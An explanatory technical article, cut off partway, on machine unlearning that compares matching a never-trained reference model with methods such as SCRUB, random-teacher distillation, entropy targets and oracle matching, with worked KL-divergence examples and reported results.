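# Unlearning by matching a reference model that never saw the data

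## What does it mean to answer as if the data had never been seen?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and much of the early motivation came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have often interpreted that right as also covering models trained on the data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this interpretation is still open to debate. Copyright disputes and worries about hazardous knowledge have since widened the field.

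The *forget set* is the training data whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* is the training data the model may keep. The *original model* was trained on both. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch with the same procedure on the retain set alone, so it cannot contain any trace of the forget set. An unlearning method turns the original model into the *unlearned model*, and the classical measure of success is how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one.

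Retraining the model without the deleted data would solve the problem, but it is impractical to do for every request. Bogen and colleagues observe that many thousands of people might ask for deletion, and that even a developer who handled the requests in batches would have to train the same model many times. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) add, in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, that owners of a deployed model often no longer have the complete training corpus. An engineer also can't find one person's record among the parameters and delete it like a row in a database. Fast methods with proofs exist for simple models. For large neural networks, according to Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) in *Attribute-to-Delete*, the provable methods tend to reduce accuracy considerably or need a different training pipeline from the start. Most practical methods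 therefore fine-tune the original model and come without a proof.

The crudest kind of fine-tuning is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set so that the model gives those examples less and less probability. Researchers usually measure this with the *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a text or a label. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Gradient ascent keeps pushing this number up, when it should stop at the value the retrained model would give. That value is not available, and it differs from example to example. A retrained image classifier will still recognise an ordinary picture of a cat from the forget set, because the retain set holds plenty of other cats, but it will give a low probability to the wrong label on a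 mislabelled picture. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. A *reference model* that never saw the forget data supplies the targets, and the original model learns to reproduce its outputs on each forget example.

### One retraining is one draw

Two runs of the same training code on the same data give slightly different models, because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The formal definitions therefore compare distributions of models. Here $A(D)$ is the random model that a training procedure $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, $F$ is the forget set, $R = D \setminus F$ is the retain set, and $U$ is the unlearning method. The method achieves *exact unlearning* if $U(A(D),F)$ has the same distribution as $A(R)$ for every forget set. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports the findings of a NeurIPS competition,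 the only known way to achieve this for deep networks is to retrain the model or parts of it.

*Approximate unlearning* asks only that the two distributions be close. Its best-known form, *(ε, δ)-unlearning*, borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. It requires, for every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R)\in O]+\delta$$

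$$\Pr[A(R)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]+\delta$$

Let $O$ be the set of models that recite a certain phone number, and suppose that 1% of retrainings would produce such a model. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the first line allows at most about 1.75% of unlearned models to recite it. The second line prevents unlearned models from reciting the number much less often than retrained ones. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. The condition also limits *membership inference*, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. An attacker with the unlearned model can do little better than one with a retrained model.

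A single retrained model is one sample from the target distribution, and samples vary. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), scores on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats (units of natural logarithm) at the 90th percentile between retrainings of small language models.

When training runs in stages, as it does for modern language models, the data alone do not determine even the distribution of retrained models, because the order of the stages also matters. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then used the same procedure on every model to unlearn one of the datasets, a safety dataset that had taught the models to refuse. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient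 ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 7.9 when the safety data had come first and by 0.18 when they had come last. A method that ignores this history cannot bring all such models to the same target. The result covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, so it does not apply to matching a reference with the help of retain data. Someone still has to decide which order of stages the retrained model should follow.

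### From weights to outputs

The definitions so far concern weights, but nobody can directly compare two distributions over billions of weights. Reference matching has the weaker aim of making the unlearned model produce the same output probabilities as the retrained model when given the same input. Yu and colleagues define this *retrain equivalence* as a small average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a test set. *SoK*, a survey of language-model unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the task in general as finding the output distribution with the smallest divergence from that of the retrained model.

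Some researchers would compare outputs even if weights were easy to compare. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that weights are a poor guide to behaviour, and illustrate this with the function $f(x)=abx$, whose weights are $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 1,000, changing $b$ by 0.01 changes the output at $x=1$ by 10. The weights (1, 6) and (6, 1) are far apart but compute the same function. This is a good argument against measuring success by the distance between two sets of weights. It is a weaker argument against (ε, δ)-unlearning, because if two distributions of models are nearly indistinguishable, so is anything computed from them, including outputs.

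Two models can agree on every output that anyone has checked and still differ internally. Evaluators therefore use the *relearning test*, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on data it was meant to forget and see how fast the knowledge returns.

### The matching objective

A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class, and a language model computes one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *distillation*, developers train one model, the student, on the output probabilities of another, the teacher, commonly to make a small model out of a large one. Matching a reference is distillation on the forget set, with the original model as the student and a model that never saw the forget set as the teacher. SCRUB,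 another method, instead pushes the student away from the original model's outputs.

The usual measure of mismatch is the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. With $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference and $p_\theta$ for the model in training, the general objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

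The first term trains the model to match the reference on the forget set. For a language model, it compares the two models' distributions at each token of the forget answer, given the tokens before it. The second term is the ordinary training loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers on the retain set, weighted by λ. Without the second term, training could change the rest of the model's behaviour, since the model uses the same weights for both sets.

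Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, train models of images and text with an objective of this form, although their target comes from an altered copy of the original model. The retain term also varies. Ren and colleagues describe a common version that keeps the model close to the original model's output distribution on retain examples. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead match, on both the retain and forget sets, a model that never saw the forget data. Both of these papers use "reference model" to mean the original model, and Lee and colleagues call the model that never saw the forget data the oracle.

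The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. Suppose three tokens could come next. The reference model spreads its probability over all three, while the original model has memorised the first.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Terms of KL(reference ‖ original), nats | −0.294 | 0.538 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
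| Terms of KL(original ‖ reference), nats | 0.529 | −0.090 | −0.069 | 0.370 |

KL(reference ‖ original) weights each token by the reference's probability. Nearly all the penalty comes from tokens 2 and 3, to which the original model gives too little probability. The penalty is large when a model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference. KL(original ‖ reference) weights each token by the original model's probability, and its penalty comes from token 1, to which that model gives too much. The model's low probabilities for tokens 2 and 3 add almost nothing.

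Both divergences reach zero when the two distributions are equal, but *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) shows why the choice between them still matters. If the original model's probabilities become more concentrated, at 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, KL(reference ‖ original) rises to 2.43 nats. Its gradient with respect to the logit of token 1, which pushes the memorised token's probability down, is about 0.50. KL(original ‖ reference) levels off near 0.68 nats, and its gradient is about 0.012, some forty times smaller. As the model approaches certainty, the second gradient vanishes but the first does not, so training with KL(original ‖ reference) can stall on the tokens that the model has memorised best.

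The derivation holds for any softmax output. Garber and Tirer tested it on masked diffusion language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which write by filling in blanks in any order. They trained one such model in the second direction towards a target that gave every token equal probability. When asked where an invented author was born, the model produced a garbled sentence that still ended in the correct "Seoul, South Korea". The second direction is still used, for instance as the forgetting loss of *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026). "Forward KL" usually means KL(target ‖ model), but some unlearning work uses it for the opposite, so a paper's formula is more reliable than its label.

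### Never saw these examples, or never saw the subject

"Never saw the data" can describe a model trained without the listed examples or one trained without any examples on their subject. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the first aim *untraining* and would reserve *unlearning* for the second. The reference model for untraining a forget set $F$ is $A(D\setminus F)$, and for unlearning it is $A(D\setminus F_{\mathrm{full}})$, where $F_{\mathrm{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept or behaviour that $F$ illustrates.

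Their illustration uses a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars, and a forget set of two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three examples still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned from the remaining circles, but gets the star wrong. A model retrained without any circles or stars gets all three wrong. The first reference gives much the same outputs as the original model on the two circles, so the KL term is close to zero and matching changes almost nothing. Matching the second reference requires a large change on the same two examples.

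The correct outcome depends on the request. Someone who withdraws personal photographs from a training set wants their effect on the model removed, but has no claim to have the model's general ability to recognise faces removed too. For a developer who wants a model without knowledge of how to build weapons, deleting a few documents is not enough. For the first kind of request, Triantafillou and colleagues use Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training on it, minus that probability after training without it. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high because no model would predict that label without training on the picture. If every example in the forget set scores low, and leaving the set out would barely change the model's other predictions, the correct untraining leaves the model as it is.

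Confusing the two aims leads to failures. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. The two aims also require different tests. If a membership inference attack fails on the forget examples, that is evidence of untraining, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the subject, which it may have learned from other documents.

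The second kind of reference is harder to define. Lee and colleagues could build one cleanly because they controlled the pretraining. They trained their original language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its counterpart on the English alone. Few subjects are as easy to separate from the rest of the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a request to forget Stephen King should cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. They conclude that such requests are matters of policy and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely listed forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues keep the wider aim but concede that it makes sense only when the concept comes from a definable part of the training data. The ability to detect edges in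 images, for example, may arise from many different training examples. With large pretrained language models, researchers often do not know what the training data was, and the forget set they use may never have been part of it.

Matching either reference does not guarantee that a model will output nothing about the forgotten data. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained on no copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because generative models generalise beyond their examples. A retrained language model may answer a question about deleted text correctly because the retain set also contains the same fact, or it may invent a plausible wrong answer. A model that matches its reference will reproduce both kinds of answer. Alkhatib and colleagues see this as a reason to drop the retrained model as the standard and put statistical limits directly on a model's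 outputs. Yoon and colleagues reply that requiring a model to output nothing about a topic, whatever the permitted data contain, is different from requiring it to remove a dataset's influence.

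## Do SCRUB and the random teacher imitate a model that never saw the data?

SCRUB and the "bad teacher" method both train a student on a teacher's outputs, so their losses look much like the matching objective. But neither teacher behaves like a retrained model. SCRUB's teacher is the original model, which was trained on all the data, and the bad teacher is an untrained network with random weights. The evidence on both methods comes mostly from image classifiers.

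### SCRUB moves away from the original model

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, introduced SCRUB. The student starts as an exact copy of the original model. On retain examples it learns to keep the original model's outputs, and on forget examples it learns to move away from them. With $p_{\mathrm{orig}}$ for the original model's output probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's, the full loss is

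$$\min_\theta\;\frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{orig}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\frac{\gamma}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{orig}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term keeps the student close to the original model on the retain set. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set's correct labels, and the constants α and γ weight these two terms. The third term has a minus sign, so training increases the student's divergence from the original model on the forget set. The formula contains neither a retrained model nor an estimate of one.

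Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the third term alone, and accuracy fell on the retain set as well as the forget set. When they trained on all three terms together, the loss oscillated, because one set of weights has to serve both purposes. SCRUB therefore alternates between *max-steps* and *min-steps*. A max-step is one pass over the forget set that increases the third term's divergence, and a min-step is one pass over the retain set that reduces the first two terms. After a few rounds the max-steps stop, and further min-steps restore accuracy on the retain set. One schedule for a small convolutional network has five rounds of both, followed by five more min-steps. The error on the forget set fell back when there were too few max-steps. Without the final min-steps, the model never had a high forget error and a low retain error at the same time.

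For some purposes this is a sensible design. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application, and that a developer who wants to remove a bias may want the model never to give the forget set's labels again. SCRUB also does well on mislabelled data. In one experiment they swapped the labels of 50 pictures from each of two classes, trained a ResNet (a standard image network) on the altered data, and then unlearned those 100 pictures. On the test set, the original model mistook one class for the other 92 times, the retrained model about 18 times, and SCRUB about 20. A retrained model gives the wrong labels a low probability, so moving SCRUB's outputs away from the original model's brings them roughly in line with a retrained model's.

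For a privacy request, however, Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forget set to be only as high as it would be after retraining, since an unusually high error can reveal that someone removed the example. Nothing in the loss stops training when the error reaches that level.

### The rewind step

For privacy requests, SCRUB has a second stage called rewinding. The developer saves a checkpoint after every epoch of SCRUB and collects validation examples that resemble the forget set, such as pictures of the same class, but that the model has never trained on. When training ends, the developer measures the final model's error on these examples, then goes back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it. The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten as much as it ever will, so whatever it still gets right on unseen pictures of that class must come from the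 retain set. This is the only step in SCRUB that estimates how a model that never saw the data would behave.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB with a membership inference attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 100 pictures from one class. The attacker trained a simple classifier to tell forget examples from unseen test examples by their losses, so 50% accuracy would be no better than guessing.

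| Model | Attack accuracy | Error on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 0% |
| SCRUB without rewinding | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% | 19.3% |
| Retrained | 54.0% | 29.3% |

Without rewinding, unlearning made the 100 pictures easier to pick out than they had been in the original model. The attacker could now recognise them by losses that were too high rather than too low. Rewinding undid most of this, but it pushed the forget error below the retrained model's. The forget error was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points over three runs.

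Rewinding made a difference in only one of the four CIFAR-10 settings in the paper's main comparison. If the forget set is an entire class, the retrained model gets every forgotten picture wrong, so a SCRUB model that does the same has the correct error. SCRUB's error can be too high when most of the class remains in the retain set, because a retrained model can then still recognise many of the forgotten pictures.

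The method has limits even there. Rewinding can only select a saved checkpoint, and Kurmanji and colleagues report runs in which the forget error was still too low when training ended. The estimate also depends on the final SCRUB model. If the max-steps have made that model worse at recognizing the whole class, its validation error will be higher than a retrained model's. Finally, the target is a single average, so a model can match it while misclassifying different pictures than a retrained model would. The same limit applies to a similar criterion that Alon and Dar (2025) use in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* to tune SCRUB and other methods. They look for settings that bring the average loss on the forget set close to the average loss on validation examples from the same classes.

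### Overshoot

The three-token example from the previous section shows what SCRUB's third term, the forget term, does to a single prediction. The retrained model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original model's are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The forget term increases the divergence in the middle column below. The last column gives the distance that matters for behaving like the retrained model.

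| Student's probabilities | KL(original ‖ student), nats | KL(retrained ‖ student), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 (start) | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (exact match) | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995 | 5.89 | 2.77 |
| 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 | 6.17 | 3.81 |

The student in the third row is 5.9 nats from the original model and 2.8 nats from the retrained model. The original model was only 0.52 nats from the retrained model, so by this measure unlearning has made the match about five times worse. The student in the last row is almost certain of a token that the retrained model gives a probability of 0.3. It is the worst match to the retrained model in the table, yet it has the best score on SCRUB's forget term.

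Gradient ascent doesn't slow the student down as it passes the exact match with the retrained model. The gradient of KL(original ‖ student) with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the original model's. For token 1 this is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, but any small difference starts the student moving. At the exact match it is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so gradient ascent keeps pushing the token's logit down. By the third row it is −0.899. Only the retain terms limit this, and they act on other examples. If the student were trained to match the retrained model instead, the gradient would be zero at the exact match.

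Georgiev and colleagues observed the effect on CIFAR-10 when they described the missing targets problem. For each randomly selected example, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of many retrained models. They then ran SCRUB and tracked how probable the unlearned models' average output was under that distribution. Forget examples reached their proper values at different times, and for many the fit then got worse as training continued. Stopping early therefore leaves some examples insufficiently forgotten, while stopping late overshoots others. In the same test, training towards a retrained model's actual outputs rarely overshot.

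The direction of the correct change is also uncertain. Retraining may hardly raise the loss on a forget example, as with the ordinary cat picture in the previous section. Georgiev and colleagues add that it can raise the loss on a retain example whose similar neighbours were removed. SCRUB gets both cases wrong because it pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on every forget example and keeps them close on every retain example.

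Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that examples are unlearned at different rates. They then tried a simple way of stopping at a different time for each example, but it did not improve privacy. They also found that unlearning can reduce the privacy of people who did not ask for deletion. After unlearning with SCRUB or one other leading method, more than half of the training examples outside the forget set leaked more about their membership than before.

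### A teacher with random weights

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use two teachers. On retain examples the student matches the original model, and on forget examples it matches a network that still has its random initial weights. With $l=1$ for a forget example and $l=0$ for a retain example, the loss is

$$L(x)=(1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{orig}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)+l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{rand}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

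Unlike SCRUB, the random-teacher method trains the student to match its teacher on the forget set. The forget term has a plus sign and reaches its minimum of zero when the student agrees with the teacher, so training cannot keep lowering it without limit. The method also needs only one pass over the forget set and 30% of the retain set, and Chundawat and colleagues measured it at about 70 times faster than retraining.

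The random network was not trained on any data, including the forget data, so with ten classes it gives each a probability of about 10%, whatever the picture shows. Equal probabilities would be a good target in the three-token example, where they are only 0.07 nats from the retrained model's, but they can be much further away for an ordinary picture of a cat. For example, the original model might give three classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, while the retrained model, which was trained on other pictures of cats, gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The original model is then 0.04 nats from the retrained one and the uniform target is 0.87 nats away, so a student that matched the random teacher perfectly would be about twenty times further from the retrained model than the original model is.

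Chundawat and colleagues themselves argue that a model that has to forget its pictures of Boeing aircraft should still classify most of them as aeroplanes. They also propose a score for how closely a model's outputs on the forget set resemble the random network's, where 1 means complete agreement. The loss trains the student towards a score of 1, but they say the ideal value is whatever a retrained model would get. In their main experiments, the retrained models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 and the unlearned models between 0.98 and 0.99.

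Those experiments merged the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 20 larger ones and then unlearned one original class, such as babies within "people". The table gives four of the results for a ResNet-18. The attack columns show the probability that a membership attack classified the forgotten pictures as training data.

| Forgotten class | Accuracy on it: original | Retrained | Random teacher | Attack: retrained | Random teacher |
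|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82% | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Lamp | 77% | 14% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Baby | 93% | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 97% | 83% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The accuracies are close to the retrained model's, even for babies and the sea, where the teacher's guesses are useless. Chundawat and colleagues also treat the low attack figures as a success. But the retrained model never trained on the pictures of the sea, so its attack figure of 0.88 is a false alarm, presumably because the attack takes confident predictions as a sign of training. A model that behaved like the retrained one would produce the same false alarm. The overall distance between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models was also greatest for babies and the sea, both in the ResNet and in a vision transformer. Those are the classes that the retrained models could still recognise.

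When the forget set is an entire class, the random teacher errs in the opposite direction. A classifier retrained without a CIFAR-10 class never predicts that class, so its accuracy on the class is 0%. Students trained with the random teacher kept an accuracy of 4% to 10%, because the teacher gives the deleted class the same probability as every other class.

The good accuracies in the table probably come more from brief training than from the random teacher. Kurmanji and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method, since no public code existed at the time, and used it to make a much larger network forget ten pictures from one CIFAR-100 class. The retrained model got 19% of the ten wrong. The random teacher's student got 66% wrong after one epoch and 96% after ten, so it moved further from the retrained model as it came closer to its teacher. SCRUB overshot here as well, with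 45% wrong, or 40% after rewinding. The random teacher also raised the error on the retain set to nearly 14%, compared with less than 1% for both SCRUB and retraining.

If such a method passes a test that compares forgotten examples with unseen ones, that is weak evidence that it matches the reference model. Georgiev and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random would pass, because it treats both groups alike. In *RULER* (2026), a variant with only the random teacher passed the output tests on tabular data. But when the forget set was 1% of the records, it moved those records further from the retain set in the model's internal representations than four other methods did.

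### Uniform targets and bounded losses

The teacher's weights turn out to matter little. Chundawat and colleagues replaced the random network with a few lines of code that gave every class the same probability plus some noise, and the results were similar. Work on language models often drops the teacher altogether and maximises the *entropy* of the student's predictions, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $u$ for the uniform distribution,

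$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\ln V-H(p)$$

so maximising entropy is the same as matching a uniform reference.

A uniform target does at least prevent the worst kind of overshoot, in which the student ends up less uncertain than the original model. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that lowering the memorised token's probability does not guarantee a more uncertain model. The last student in the overshoot table, for example, has an entropy of 0.02 nats, against 0.39 for the original model.

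Researchers disagree about why uniform outputs would be right. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) treats high entropy as a substitute for the behaviour of a model that never acquired the knowledge. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) recommends it to avoid that behaviour. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the retain set of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When they asked it about the other authors, it often made up answers without expressing uncertainty. It said that one author's father was a renowned makeup artist and his or her mother a research scientist, when the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed. GPT-4o judged the answers to 74% of the forget questions to be hallucinations of this kind. Yuan and colleagues worry that people would believe such answers, and that the person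 who asked for deletion might have to publish the truth to correct them.

That is a reasonable objection to retraining as the goal. It also counts against using uniform outputs to imitate a retrained model, because the TOFU model gave fluent, specific, made-up answers, and a model that gives every token equal probability cannot write a sentence. A language model that has no information about an author's parents would still give "a" a high probability after "her father was".

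Recent methods restrict the uniform target to reduce this damage. *What Should LLMs Forget* applies it only to tokens that carry the knowledge in question. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* evens out only the tokens that the original model ranked highest. *BLADE* (2026) stops pushing once a token's entropy reaches a set fraction τ of the maximum, with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;\tau\ln V-H(p)\big)$$

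For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 11.8 nats. If τ were 0.5, training would stop at 5.9 nats, which is as uncertain as an even choice among about 360 tokens. That may be about right for an unfamiliar surname, but it is far too much where only two tokens are plausible. The cap is the same for every token, even though a retrained model's uncertainty varies between tokens.

A loss can also limit overshoot through its shape. JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, developed for language models, uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This measure compares each of two distributions with their average $M$:

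$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. JensUn trains the model towards a fixed reply, "No idea", on forget questions and keeps it close to the original model on retain questions. The fixed reply gives training an endpoint, which gradient ascent lacks. The limit on the divergence keeps the early steps moderate. For example, if the model gives the first token of the reply a probability of 0.001, the KL divergence from the target is 6.9 nats, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69.

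Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions about lesser-known historical facts. They counted a fact as remembered if the model gave it in reply to any of several paraphrases of the question. The original model remembered 76% of the facts. The unlearned model remembered none, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 60%. Gradient ascent also brought the figure to zero, but the MMLU score dropped to 23% and the model could no longer answer any of the retain questions. After 600 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated text, the JensUn model again answered 27% of the forget questions. With ten times as much unlearning before the fine-tuning, it answered 8%.

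The bounded loss thus prevents runaway training, but the developer chooses "No idea" as the target. Singh and colleagues found that other target strings worked equally well, and they suggest alternatives such as rows of "#" or commas. A model that had never read about the Cod Wars would be unlikely to answer with either, and the TOFU result suggests that it would more often make something up.

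## What happens when the retrained model's outputs are known or can be predicted?

A developer who knew the retrained model's outputs would not need a substitute like "No idea". Georgiev and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They first retrained models without the forget set and used those models' outputs as targets, which shows how well matching can work at its best. They then predicted the outputs from the influence of each training example, as a developer who wanted to avoid retraining would have to do.

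### Oracle matching

Georgiev and colleagues call the retrained model the oracle, and the first procedure *oracle matching*. It has five steps:

1. Start from a copy of the original model.
2. Draw a random sample of the retain set and add the whole forget set to it.
3. Take a batch of these examples and compute the current model's logits for each one.
4. Compare them with the retrained model's logits for the same examples, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference.
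5. After a full pass over the examples, draw a new retain sample and repeat, for up to eight passes in all.

With $z_\theta(x)$ for the current model's logits, $z_{\mathrm{ret}}(x)$ for the retrained model's and $R'$ for the retain sample, the loss is

$$\min_\theta\sum_{x\in F\cup R'}\lVert z_\theta(x)-z_{\mathrm{ret}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The general matching objective in the first section uses the correct labels as targets on the retain set. Oracle matching uses the retrained model's outputs there too, because deletion can also change the right output on retain examples similar to the deleted ones.

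Squared error also replaces the KL divergence, though it penalises some harmless differences. For example, adding 1 to every logit increases the loss without changing the probabilities.

### KLoM, a measure of the match

Because retrained models vary, Georgiev and colleagues compare groups of models, using the *KL divergence of margins*, or KLoM. A classifier's margin on a picture is how far the correct class's logit exceeds the other classes' logits, and a large margin means a confident correct answer.

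They train 100 models on the retain set alone. They train another 100 on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each. Every picture then has 100 margins from retrained models and 100 from unlearned ones. They sort each group into a histogram with 20 bins, $H_{\mathrm{ret}}$ and $H_{\mathrm{unl}}$, and compute

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(H_{\mathrm{ret}}(x)\,\|\,H_{\mathrm{unl}}(x)\big)$$

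Suppose half of the retrained margins fall in one bin and half in another. If the unlearned margins split 80% to 20% between the same bins, the score is 0.22. If they all fell in other bins, the divergence would be infinite, so Georgiev and colleagues assign a probability of 0.00001 to any bin that is empty in only one histogram, which makes the score 10.8. The highest possible score is about 12. They report the 95th percentile separately for the forget, retain and validation sets, so a low figure requires a close match on nearly every picture in the set.

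A damaged model can pass a test that only compares forgotten examples with unseen ones. On U-LiRA, a demanding test of this kind from Hayes and colleagues, gradient ascent could score almost perfectly by giving up about 20% of validation accuracy. KLoM would measure this damage as a difference from the retrained models. It also needs on the order of 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA.

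However, KLoM is computed separately for each picture. For example, half of the retrained models might recognise both of two similar pictures, while the other half recognise neither. If half of the unlearned models recognised only the first picture and the other half only the second, they could have the same histograms as the retrained models and a perfect score.

The measure also needs many models. If one of 100 retrained margins falls in a bin with no unlearned margins, it adds 0.07 to the score. With ten models and the same minimum probability, it would add 0.92, so two groups of ten models trained the same way could look quite different by chance. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) still compared 100 models with 100 when it tested gradient ascent on CIFAR-10. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used a larger network, a ResNet-50, and computed KLoM with a sample size of ten and ten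 bins, so small differences in its scores are hard to interpret.

### How close the match was

Georgiev and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-9, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and tried nine forget sets, three random and six made up of related pictures, such as dogs facing the same way. They also trained a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, and tried one random forget set of 500 pictures and two sets of 200 pictures, each drawn from one kind of subject within a broader class. These are harder tests than deleting a whole class, because the retrained model can still recognise some of the forgotten pictures.

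On both datasets, oracle matching brought the unlearned models close to the retrained ones on the forget, retain and validation sets. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while a new model trained from scratch on the retain set needed more than 60% to come as close on the forget set. The 5% excludes the compute used to train the retrained model that supplied the targets, so the comparison only measures how fast a model can learn the targets once they are available.

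The earlier methods did much worse, and often scored worse overall than the original model with no unlearning. Ordinary training on the retain set hardly changed the outputs on the forget set. SCRUB gave acceptable scores only if the learning rate was within a range spanning less than a factor of ten, while oracle matching tolerated a much wider range.

The fine-tuned model also matched the retrained model on pictures it was not fine-tuned on. A retain sample of about 4% of the training data, or 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, was enough for a good match on most of the retain set. The small sample size matters for the predicted version of the method, since every picture in the sample needs its own predictions.

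A minority of retain and validation pictures still had outputs that differed from the retrained models', and the largest errors were on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting. A retrained model has trained on the retain pictures many times and is very confident about them, but briefly fine-tuning the original model on a small sample may make it less confident about the retain pictures outside that sample.

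### Why matching converges faster

The missing-targets problem explains why gradient ascent fails. To find out whether matching has any other advantage, Georgiev and colleagues studied *ridge regression*, which fits a linear prediction $\theta^\top x$ by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of θ. This problem has exactly one solution, so gradient descent on the retain set eventually reaches the retrained model without any targets for the forget set.

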